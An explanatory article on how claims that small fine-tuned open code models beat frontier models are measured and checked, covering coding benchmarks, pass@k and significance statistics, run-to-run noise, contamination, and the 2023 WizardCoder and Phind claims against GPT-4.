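# Do small fine-tuned open code models beat frontier models? How the benchmark comparisons are made and checked

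## What is being claimed when a small open model beats a frontier model?

Some companies that build large language models for writing code sell access to a model but keep its parameters, the numbers learned in training, private. Others publish the parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. These are called open-weight models, or open models for short. Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given date, and users can usually access them only through a company's paid service.

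Since 2023, developers of small open models have often reported that their model, after some extra training, matches or beats a far larger frontier model on a coding benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with automatically graded answers. Similar claims also appear for models with no extra training. In October 2026, the GitHub user slee-persis announced in *GVS5H* that "Five Qwen3.8-27B Models Match Claude Fable 5 on LiveCodeBench Hard". Qwen3.8-27B is an open model with 27 billion parameters, and Claude Fable 5 is a frontier model from Anthropic. According to the tagline, this can be done at a fifth of the price, or on a single graphics processor.

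Buyers care because a true claim of this kind saves them money and lets them keep their code on their own computers. Researchers are affected less directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) points out that benchmark scores help determine which training recipe others adopt, so a faulty score can misdirect later research. People who track how fast open models follow the frontier often measure the delay between a frontier model's release and the first open model with an equal score, and a false match makes that delay look shorter than it is. This also matters for safety policy, because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public.

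### Size and fine-tuning

"Small" refers to the number of parameters, which can be counted in two ways. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text through only a few of the network's many blocks. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count, the parameters used on any one piece of text, largely determines how much computation it needs. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), the announcement of a coding model, gives the size as 276B-A12B, meaning 276 billion parameters in total and 12 billion active. That model has ten times as many total parameters as a conventional 27-billion-parameter model but uses less than half as many on each piece of text. Frontier developers rarely publish either figure, so the frontier model's size is often a guess.

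A base model has been pre-trained on large collections of text and code but not yet tuned to follow instructions or act as an agent. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, targeted dataset or by reinforcement learning. Developers often combine several fine-tuning methods.

The oldest way to fine-tune a small model uses examples that people wrote. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT models further on Python files from GitHub and named the result Codex. A Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of their test problems at the first attempt, while GPT-J, a general open model twenty times its size, solved 11.6%. It is therefore not surprising in itself when a small specialised model beats a larger general one, although GPT-J was not a frontier model.

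Developers can also train a small model on a stronger model's outputs. They collect the stronger model's answers, or records of its whole working sessions, usually discard the ones that fail their tests, and train the small model to imitate the rest. The stronger model is sometimes the frontier model that the small model is later compared against.

Reinforcement learning against tests needs no example answers. The model attempts a task, a program runs the tests, and training makes the behaviour that led to a pass more likely. How much this adds depends on the starting model. Cognition built SWE-2 Flash from Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, with an extra stage of training before the reinforcement learning. The score rose from 0.9% to 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 17.4% to 60.1% on DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark of software tasks that the company Datacurve wrote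 from scratch. Cognition's larger SWE-2 gained much less over its starting model, Kimi K3, which had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a gain of 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks.

### Three kinds of benchmark

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues published with Codex, tests single functions. It has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The team wrote them by hand because GitHub, the source of their training data, already held solutions to many existing problems. The documentation of EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, prints the first one. With the instruction reworded and a shorter example in place of the original two, it looks like this:

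```
def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool:
    """ True if some pair in the list differs by less than the threshold.
    >>> has_close_elements([7.0, 1.5, 7.2], 0.5)
    True
    """
```

The model has to write the body of the function. Sorting the list and comparing neighbours would do:

```
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return any(b - a < threshold for a, b in zip(ordered, ordered[1:]))
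```

The grading program then calls the function on other inputs. One test uses the numbers 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0 and 2.2 with a threshold of 0.3, and the correct output is True. In the next test, the threshold drops to 0.05 and the correct output is False, because the closest pair is 0.1 apart. The model solves the problem only if its function passes every test. Problems of this length vary a lot in difficulty. The 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 90% chance of writing a correct function to add one to each number in a list, but a 0.5% chance on a task about scrambling and restoring a string in groups of three characters.

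Problems from programming competitions are harder. A contestant reads a puzzle and writes a complete solution that has to produce the right output on hidden inputs. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), the usual benchmark of this kind, keeps adding new problems so that models are less likely to have trained on them. The problems are still self-contained, with no existing software to read or repair.

Repository tasks are closer to a programmer's job. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects. Each task is based on a change that the project accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that included at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The average codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the human solution changes about 33 lines on average. For OpenAI's *Introducing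 SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 that the developers had judged clear and fairly tested. This subset became a standard test for coding agents, which are models that can open files, run commands and react to the results. OpenAI has since stopped using it, as it explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

### One repository task, from issue to hidden tests

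According to the SWE-bench documentation, each task includes the project, the exact state of its code, the issue text, the code change that human developers merged (the gold patch) and two lists of tests. The agent receives only the code and the issue text.

One of the 500 tasks concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline character. Django checked each username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, but in Python `$` also matches just before a final newline. Grosse identified the two pieces of code at fault and suggested a pattern that begins with `\A` and ends with `\Z`.

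*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) describes how two agents handled a Django bug. Both found the right file and put the suggested pattern in both places that needed it. One agent wrote two test scripts that failed because Django's settings were missing, then a third that tested the patterns on their own. It submitted the change without running Django's existing tests. The other agent confirmed the bug before editing the code, then ran the 494 tests for Django's login system.

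None of this conduct affects the score. The harness is the program that supplies a model's prompts, tools, limits and retries. It applies the agent's change to the code and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the test file from a later Django release, shows what such tests look like. The tests run each validator on a list of bad usernames, including "trailingnewline" followed by a newline, and check that it raises an error for every one. This is a fail-to-pass test, because the old code fails it and repaired code passes it. Pass-to-pass tests cover behaviour that worked before and must still work. An agent gets credit only if both groups pass.

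The human developer kept the opening `^` and changed only the end of the pattern, because `^` and `\A` behave identically here. Both agents' patches are therefore written differently from the gold patch but behave the same way, and the tests check only behavior.

### The parts of a comparison claim

A claim such as "our model beats that one" depends on at least six choices. The *GVS5H* headline specifies only some of them.

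| Part | In the headline | What a reader still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Five Qwen3.8-27B models | Whether anyone trained them further, and how the five work together |
| Baseline version | Claude Fable 5 | Which settings, including how long it may reason |
| Problem set | LiveCodeBench Hard | Which problems, and from what dates |
| Harness | Nothing | Prompts, tools and limits on each side |
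| Attempts | Five models | How many tries each side gets, and how the final answer is chosen |
| Who ran each side | Nothing | Whether the baseline score is a fresh run or a copied figure |

A change in any one of them can change the gap, including which version of the baseline is used. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a benchmark that Cognition publishes itself, SWE-2 scored 50.0%, above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 47.5% but below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53.3%. Whether SWE-2 "beats OpenAI's model" therefore depends on the release. The version of the developer's own model matters just as much, since the developer can tune and retest many versions and publish the best.

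The choice of problem set can greatly affect how two models compare. SWE-2 led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 92.8% to 91.4%, but trailed it by 27.3% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4, a later version of the same benchmark. SWE-2 is a large model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, but smaller models show the same pattern. SWE-2 Flash, which has a tenth as many parameters, scored about the same as SWE-2 on FrontierCode 2.0 (24.0% against 23.8%) but 13 points lower on DeepSWE 1.1. A developer who reported only the FrontierCode result would be accurate but would mislead most readers. Scores published under the same benchmark name can also come from different tests. The research group Epoch AI bases its SWE-bench Verified scores on 484 of the 500 tasks, and it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026.

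Harness effects appeared in the first SWE-bench comparison. Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, SWE-Llama 7B and 13B, on issues and human-written fixes from 37 other projects. No model at the time could process a whole codebase, so a search program picked the files to show. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved nearly three times as many issues as the 13B model, 1.97% against 0.70%. When the researchers instead gave both models exactly the files that the human fix had edited, Claude 2 solved 110 issues and the 13B model 91, a lead of about a fifth. The 13B model gained more from being given the right files, but an unsolved bug has no human fix to identify them.

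A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. On HumanEval, GPT-J's pass@1 is 11.6% and the largest Codex model's is 28.8%, a gap of about 17 points. GPT-J's pass@100 is 27.7%, only about one point below Codex's pass@1, but those two scores measure different quantities.

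A model's score also depends on who ran the benchmark. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% using a different harness. They found that some models often failed tasks because they did not call the tools the harness offered. An outsider's run can therefore make an open model look worse than it is, while a developer's own run can show it at its best. Rerunning every model in one harness is the obvious remedy, but Johnson and Helm note that a full run of one agent benchmark can cost more than $2,000, and many developers copy the baseline's published score instead. The SWE-bench project maintains a list of results for models run in the same minimal harness, though its maintainers warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of that harness are not necessarily comparable.

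### When a model has met the problems before

A comparison can be sound in all six parts and still mislead if one of the models has already trained on the problems. Contamination means that a model's training data contains test problems, their solutions or close variants. Benchmaxxing means optimising a model toward a benchmark without training on its test examples, for instance by generating thousands of similar problems in the same format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses "benchleaking" to mean that a benchmark's own test examples enter the training data, so that the score partly reflects recall.

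Either model in a comparison can score higher because its training data included the test problems. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the internet text used to train large models probably included SWE-bench's tasks, which all come from public GitHub projects. A small model's fine-tuning data can also contain test problems, and so can the data used to train its base model. In the second case, the developer who fine-tuned the model may not know, even after cleaning the fine-tuning data thoroughly.

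## How is a pass rate computed, and how big must a lead be?

A coding benchmark records a pass or failure for each attempt at each problem. A formula converts these results into a percentage, and a statistical test estimates how easily chance alone could produce the gap between two percentages. Both matter for claims about small models because two runs of the same model under identical conditions can differ by several points.

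### From attempts to pass@k

If a model attempts a problem *n* times and *c* of the attempts pass, the estimate of pass@1 is *c*/*n*. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes. Chen and colleagues point out that estimating it from exactly *k* attempts gives results that vary a lot from one set of attempts to the next, so they made 200 attempts at each problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for every *k* up to 100.

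Their formula comes from counting groups. Write C(n, k) for the number of different groups of *k* attempts that one can pick from *n*. Since *n* − *c* attempts failed, C(n−c, k) of those groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one pass is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average of this figure over all problems.

If a model passes 3 of 10 attempts at a problem, its pass@1 is 0.30. There are 252 ways to pick five of those ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

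Chen and colleagues showed that a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives too low an answer on average. With a failure rate of 0.7, the formula makes the chance of five failures in a row 0.7 to the fifth power, which gives a pass@5 of only 0.83. But 0.7 is itself an estimate from ten attempts. Raising it to a power amounts to putting each attempt back before drawing the next one, so the same failure can count several times.

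A small example shows the bias. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing and makes two attempts, so its true pass@2 is 0.75. If both attempts fail (a 25% chance), both formulas give 0. If both pass (also 25%), both formulas give 1. If only one passes (50%), the simple formula gives 0.75 and the group formula gives 1. On average, the simple formula gives 0.625 and the group formula gives 0.75, the true value. The group formula is right on average for any *n* because every group of *k* attempts has the same chance, (1 − p)^k, of failing completely, where *p* is the model's true chance of passing. The simple formula's error shrinks as attempts are added, so a model could score higher just because someone sampled it more often.

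This matters because evaluators often make more attempts per problem with some models than with others. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), the developers of StarCoder, an open code model, made 200 attempts per problem with open models but 20 with models they accessed through a paid service. With the group formula, fewer attempts make the paid models' scores noisier but not systematically higher or lower.

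### Retries, selectors and reliability

Pass@k relies on the benchmark's own tests to pick out the successful attempt, but a programmer with a real bug has no such tests. A system that makes *n* attempts and submits one (best-of-n) needs another way to choose, called a selector. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra fine-tuning. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests picked the best of 100. Selecting by the model's average confidence in each token (a word or piece of a word) gave 44.5%, about a sixth of the possible gain. A best-of-n score is therefore comparable with other best-of-n scores, but not with pass@1 or pass@k.

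Some users care more about consistency. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark with customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Its estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). For the problem with three passes in ten, pass^2 is 3/45, or about 0.07, and pass^5 is zero. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition, for both measures, that no attempt changes anything a later attempt will encounter. A coding agent's harness must therefore restore the project's files between attempts.

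The two measures can differ widely. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran open models ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One was DeepSWE-preview, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model unrelated to Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark. It had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% in the harness used for its training.

The average pass rate doesn't determine pass@5 or pass^5. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The real values are much closer together because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves some nearly every time and others almost never, and retries don't help with either. More generally, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden condition, pass^k is at least as high as the average pass rate raised to the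 power *k*.

### Temperature, prompts and code extraction

A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

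The best temperature depends on both the measure and the model. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a correct one. In the minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at 0. Devstral-2, a larger open model, scored 63.5% at its recommended 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. Running both at temperature 0 would therefore be unfair to DeepSWE-preview, whose score drops by 11 points while Devstral-2's barely changes.

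The grading program also has to find the code in the model's reply. HumanEval dates from a time when models only continued a text. Chen and colleagues gave Codex the start of a function and stopped it when it began something new at the left margin, such as another function or a print statement. Otherwise, it would have kept writing more functions. But if a solution calls a helper function that would be defined further down, this rule cuts off the helper and the solution fails.

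A chat model often replies with a paragraph of explanation, the whole function again, and an example of its use. If the grader runs the entire reply as Python, it gets a syntax error. If it extracts only the function, it may drop the import lines from the original prompt, and a correct function that relies on them will crash. Both failures count as wrong answers, even though the model solved the problem. Evaluators who build their prompts and extraction rules around their own model can therefore unintentionally lower the baseline's score.

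### The standard error of a score

Even with perfect grading, a score depends on which problems happen to be in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems as a random sample from a much larger set of possible ones. If a model makes one attempt at each of *N* problems and passes a share *p*, the standard error, meaning the typical size of the sampling error, is:

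SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

The standard error is about 3.6 points for a score of 70% on HumanEval's 164 problems and about 1.9 points for a score of 77% on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a HumanEval score of 70% is compatible with a true rate between 63% and 77%.

The formula assumes that the problems are independent of each other, which is doubtful when many of them share a source. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. SWE-bench's tasks come from just 12 projects, so the figure of 1.9 points may also be too low.

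Now take one of the best-known claims of 2023, which set a fine-tuned open model's 73.2% on HumanEval against 67.0% for GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. The lead is 6.2 points, or about ten problems. The standard errors are 3.5 points for the first score and 3.7 for the second. For two independent results, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

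√(3.46² + 3.67²) ≈ 5.04 points

The lead is therefore 6.2 / 5.04, or about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly −4 to +16 points, and the lead would need to be about 10 points to pass the usual 5% test. The open model may well have been better, but these two numbers alone are weak evidence for it.

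### Comparing problem by problem

That calculation treats the two models as if they had taken different exams. They answered the same 164 problems, and models tend to find the same problems easy. Problems that both solve or both fail reveal nothing about which model is better, so a sharper test looks only at the discordant problems, those that exactly one model solved. If A and B are equally good, each discordant problem is a coin flip. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the size of the lead in standard errors as:

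z = (A's wins − B's wins) / √(A's wins + B's wins)

The published scores for 2023 don't show how many problems were discordant, so the table gives four invented cases. In each, A solves 120 problems and B solves 110, nearly the same scores as in the real claim. The p-value is the chance that two equally good models would differ by at least this much in either direction.

| Only A solves | Only B solves | Both solve | Neither solves | Lead in standard errors | p-value |
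|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 108 | 42 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 34 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 20 | 90 | 24 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 30 | 80 | 14 | 1.2 | 0.28 |

The same ten-problem lead is strong evidence in the first row and weak evidence in the last. The last row gives the same 1.2 standard errors as the calculation above because it is close to what we would expect if the models' successes were unrelated.

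*Eval-Arena*, which compared thousands of pairs of models, found that the smallest significant gap on HumanEval was 4.9 points and the largest non-significant gap was 9.8. A lead of 6.2 points falls inside that range, so only the problem-by-problem results could show whether it is significant. For models that solve about half the problems, Wang puts the typical threshold for significance on HumanEval at about 8 points in a paired test and 11 in an unpaired one.

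A paired test requires a record of which problems each model solved. A developer who copies the baseline's percentage from an announcement cannot run one unless the baseline's owner has also published its per-problem results. For SWE-bench Verified, task-by-task results for 134 systems are public.

Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark shows how much the discordant counts matter. On its 113 tasks, with four runs of each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 54%. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* reports that GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks and Opus 4.8 on 22, with 34 ties. That is a lead of 3.9 standard errors, far beyond chance. Treating the scores as two independent single runs would have given only about 2.0. The essay still calls the result useless for its author's purposes, because only one of the four Rust tasks on which the models differed resembled his recent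 work, and a significance test does not measure that resemblance.

The other case is a tie between three frontier models, which Ehrenberg (2026) describes in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*. Each model solved 33 of 95 tasks. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three, and 55 by at least one, so an average pair disagreed on 28 tasks. With that much disagreement, one model would need a lead of about 11 tasks, or 11 points, to pass the 5% test. The three models lead the fourth by just four tasks, though Ehrenberg says they "stand alone" ahead of it.

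### Noise between runs and the choice of problems

A score can change for two reasons. The same model may answer the same problem differently next time, and a different set of problems may suit it better or worse. Wang calls the first prediction noise and the second data noise, and shows that their variances (squared standard errors) add up to the score's total variance. Running the model more times on the same problems reduces only the prediction noise.

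Miller works through a case in which problem difficulty is spread evenly, from problems the model never solves to problems it always solves. Two-thirds of the variance then comes from the model's randomness and one-third from the choice of problems. Averaging runs reduces only the variance from randomness, so four runs halve the total. On 164 problems, the standard error would fall from 3.9 points with one run to 2.8 with four, and no number of runs would bring it below 2.3.

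Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise between runs. At a lower temperature, a model may always solve a problem it previously solved 60% of the time, and never solve one it previously solved 40% of the time. The runs agree more, but the result depends more on which problems the benchmark contains. Wang found this pattern on CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what code does. Most of the noise came from variation between runs at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of problems at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

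Pairing and averaging over runs work well together. Wang found that when two models are similar in strength, run noise usually exceeds the problem noise that remains after pairing. Using both methods on HumanEval can reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Published error bars often cover only one of the two sources of variation, which are differences between runs and the choice of tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and revise 32 web applications, reports the spread over three runs for closed models and states that this spread doesn't account for the choice of applications. It ran the open models only once, so their scores have no measured spread.

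When a benchmark uses a language model as a grader, the grader's inconsistency is a third source of noise. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals* regraded existing solutions from the first version of Senior SWE-Bench ten times each with the same grading model, and the verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. Ehrenberg's update replaced the single grader with a panel of two models, which made repeated verdicts more consistent.

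### How much coding agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues made the most detailed measurement so far of how much SWE-bench Verified scores vary between runs. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in one harness averaged 23.9%, but individual runs scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. A developer who published only the best run would have reported a score 2.5 points above the average.

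Runs differed even at temperature 0. Small rounding differences, which depend on how the hardware groups its calculations, can change which token scores highest. Since an agent's later steps depend on everything before them, one different token can change whether it solves the task. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search", looked inside a single file, and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

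Scores on small subsets vary even more. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which has 50 of the 500 tasks, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same harness scored 54% and 68%. Most other entries on that leaderboard have a single run.

Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, each model needs roughly 16 × (s/d)² runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the difference. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 2-point lead takes about 9 runs of each model, and detecting a 1-point lead takes about 36. At $2,000 a run, the 72 runs needed to detect a 1-point lead would cost $144,000. A single run of each model can be enough to detect a 10-point lead.

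These figures cover only the variation between runs. Devstral-2's score of 63.5% had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, but the standard error formula, which also accounts for the choice of tasks, gives about 2.2 points. Thirty-six runs could show that one model is a point better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500. Repeated runs also can't correct for contamination, because a model that has memorised a solution can benefit from it every time.

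## Did the fine-tuned models of 2023 really beat GPT-4?

Meta released Code Llama, a family of open code models, on August 24, 2023. Over the next two days, two groups announced that their fine-tuned versions of the 34-billion-parameter model had beaten GPT-4 on HumanEval. The first was Phind, a startup with an AI programming assistant. Its post on the forum Hacker News, *Beating GPT-4 on HumanEval with a fine-tuned CodeLlama-34B* (rushingcreek, 2023), reported scores of 67.6% and 69.5% for two tuned models, compared with 67% for GPT-4. Phind had trained them on about 80,000 programming problems with solutions, which took three hours on 32 graphics processors. A day later, WizardLM, a team that included Microsoft researchers, released WizardCoder-34B with a score of 73.2%.

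These leads amount to about one, four and ten problems out of 164. Phind generated only one answer to each problem. Even WizardCoder's ten-problem lead is only about 1.2 standard errors, as calculated above. The bigger dispute was over GPT-4's score.

### Which GPT-4?

The 67% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). For benchmarks of this kind, OpenAI tested the base model, before the reinforcement learning from human feedback that prepared GPT-4 for use as an assistant. The version people used in August had this further training and scored much higher. According to The Decoder's *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark*, the WizardLM team itself noted that GPT-4 scored 82% through OpenAI's paid interface at the end of August, and that the older GPT-3.5 scored 72.5%.

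WizardLM's *WizardCoder* model card compares the model's 73.2% with a March score of 67.0% for GPT-4 and an August score of 72.5% for GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's March report, GPT-3.5 had scored only 48.1%. The card's baselines imply that GPT-3.5 was better at coding than GPT-4, which should have warned readers that the two scores came from different setups. Tech Newsday's *Open source models race to beat GPT-4 on coding tasks* (2023) objected within days that WizardLM had chosen GPT-4's March score over its August one.

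In Phind's announcement, rushingcreek defended the 67% figure, arguing that there was no concrete evidence that GPT-4 had become better at coding since March, and that the higher scores lacked the contamination analysis OpenAI had done for its figure. That analysis found that 25% of HumanEval overlapped with GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored 65.58% on the remaining problems, so the overlap seemed to have added little.

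Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same check on the later training, and Phind had some reason to worry about it. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) point out that a company selling access to a model receives benchmark problems whenever outsiders test the model on them. If the company trains on a sample of its traffic, those problems can end up in the next version's training data. They also searched GitHub for HumanEval's prompts and found each one at least 43 times.

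The 67% is therefore GPT-4's score after pre-training alone, with a published estimate of contamination, while the 82% is the score a customer could get in August, with unknown contamination. The 82% is the better baseline for the claims of Phind and WizardLM, because their models were tuned too. The open models came out ahead only when tuned versions of Code Llama were compared with an untuned GPT-4. Among base models, GPT-4's 67% is 13 points above the 53.7% of Code Llama's Python variant, the stronger of the two models that Phind tuned. Among tuned models, GPT-4's 82% is about 9 points above WizardCoder's score.

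Phind was probably right that GPT-4 had not improved much since March. On August 24 and 25, the developer Owen Colegrove (emrgnt-cmplxty on GitHub) tested several versions of the paid models and published the results there in *Zero-Shot Replication Framework*. The March version of GPT-4 scored 86.0% on HumanEval and the June version 84.1%. The gap between 67% and these scores must therefore come mostly from the further training, the prompts or both, rather than from upgrades after March.

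### How Evol-Instruct produces training data

WizardCoder's training data came from a method called Evol-Instruct, which uses a language model to turn simple programming exercises into harder ones. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, first applied it to StarCoder, which has 15 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with Code Alpaca, a set of about 20,000 programming instructions with answers.
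2. Ask a language model, usually GPT-3.5, to make each instruction a little harder. The prompt suggests adding a constraint, replacing a common requirement with a rarer one, requiring more steps of reasoning, including faulty code as a misleading reference, or demanding a faster or more memory-efficient solution.
3. Have the language model answer the new instructions.
4. Fine-tune the small model on the original data plus everything produced so far, then measure its score.
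5. Repeat with the harder instructions until the score drops, and keep the best model.

One of their examples begins with a request for a database query that finds all items in the category "clothes". The first round excludes one brand, and the second adds a price range. The third also requires the colour to be red or blue and asks for only the first ten results when sorted by date.

Training on harder exercises raised scores even when the number of exercises stayed about the same. In the revised version of the paper, Luo and colleagues trained StarCoder on sets of about 20,000 examples each. It scored 45.7% on HumanEval after training on the original exercises and 56.1% after training on only the harder ones from the first round. The method also doesn't depend much on copying a stronger model. When a tuned version of Code Llama wrote the data instead of GPT-3.5, the 34-billion-parameter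 WizardCoder still reached 70.1%.

### Choosing a model by its test score

Critics said the team had used HumanEval, the benchmark on which it then reported its success, to decide when to stop producing training data. The first version of the paper, from June 2023, supports this. Luo and colleagues wrote that they measured pass@1 on HumanEval after each round, stopped when it fell, and chose the model with the highest score. That model came from the third round, which had about 78,000 examples. They report a dataset of the same size for WizardCoder-34B, so the August model appears to rely on the same choice.

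In the revised version, Luo and colleagues replaced HumanEval in this step with "an external dev set", a separate set of problems for making such decisions. They also added a test on problems from MBPP, another collection of short Python exercises, and the third round scored best there too. This weakens the objection, since a separate set of problems would have led to the same choice. But the team had already published that choice, and the new test covers only the number of rounds. HumanEval scores could still have influenced other decisions, such as the training settings.

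Choosing the version of a model that scores highest on a test set inflates the reported score, even if the model never trained on a test problem. Some versions do better on the 164 problems partly by chance.

Suppose a team has four equally good versions that would each solve 70% of all possible problems of this kind, and that any two of them differ on 20 of HumanEval's problems. The luck specific to each version then has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, and the best of the four will score about 72% on average. With 20 versions, the best will average between 73% and 74%. On new problems, the winner will drop back to 70%.

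An error of two points is much smaller than WizardCoder's improvement of almost 20 points over its base model, so choosing among four rounds can't explain that improvement. But two points is about a third of the 6.2-point lead over GPT-4.

Matton and colleagues compare this kind of selection to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. To look for its effects, they had people write 161 new Python problems in the style of HumanEval, called Less Basic Python Problems. Across all models, higher HumanEval scores went with higher scores on the new problems. But among models from the same family, a higher HumanEval score often went with a lower score on the new problems, and models that scored between 75% and 80% on HumanEval differed widely on the new set. Matton and colleagues suggest that developers may have released the versions that did best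 on public benchmarks, though they had no direct evidence of how developers chose.

WizardCoder's gains were also much larger on HumanEval than on MBPP. Luo and colleagues report that the 34-billion-parameter model gained 17.8 points over its base model on HumanEval, averaged over many samples, and 5.0 on MBPP. The 15-billion-parameter model gained 23.7 points on HumanEval and 8.2 on MBPP. Either selection or training problems that happened to resemble HumanEval's could produce this pattern.

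Some evidence supports the second explanation. Matton and colleagues trained a model of their own on a public Evol-Instruct dataset, and its score rose by 14 points on HumanEval but by only 1 on MBPP. They found an equivalent problem in the dataset for almost every HumanEval problem. That dataset has 110,000 examples, so it isn't the one used to train WizardCoder. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how closely WizardCoder's training data resembled HumanEval, and the ratings were low and did not rise from round to round. They also describe a filter that retrieves the five training examples closest to each test problem and removes any that GPT-4 judges to be a match.

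Phind's training data is private, so outsiders couldn't check it for similar problems. The company reported finding no contaminated examples, but it searched only for exact matches of 50-character passages. LMSYS (2023) found that reworded test problems can get past text-matching checks.

### More tests for the same problems

A wrong program can also pass HumanEval because the tests are too few or too easy. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that returns the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. Its function passed all of HumanEval's tests even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python type that doesn't preserve order.

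Their program, EvalPlus, adds tests automatically. It prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing inputs to get about 30 difficult new inputs per problem. It then makes small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers wrote conditions that filter out invalid inputs, such as a negative number where the problem requires a positive one. The grader runs the model's function and the reference solution on every input, and the model fails the problem if any output differs.

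This only works if the reference solutions are correct, and the researchers found faults in 18 of them. One faulty solution, a function for checking dates, rejected December 31 because of missing brackets. The researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has more than 750 tests per problem on average, compared with fewer than ten in HumanEval.

The table shows the scores Liu and colleagues reported for the main models in the dispute. The first two columns use greedy decoding, and the last averages over many sampled answers, which they did not collect for GPT-4.

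| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | HumanEval+, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | – |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 62.5 |
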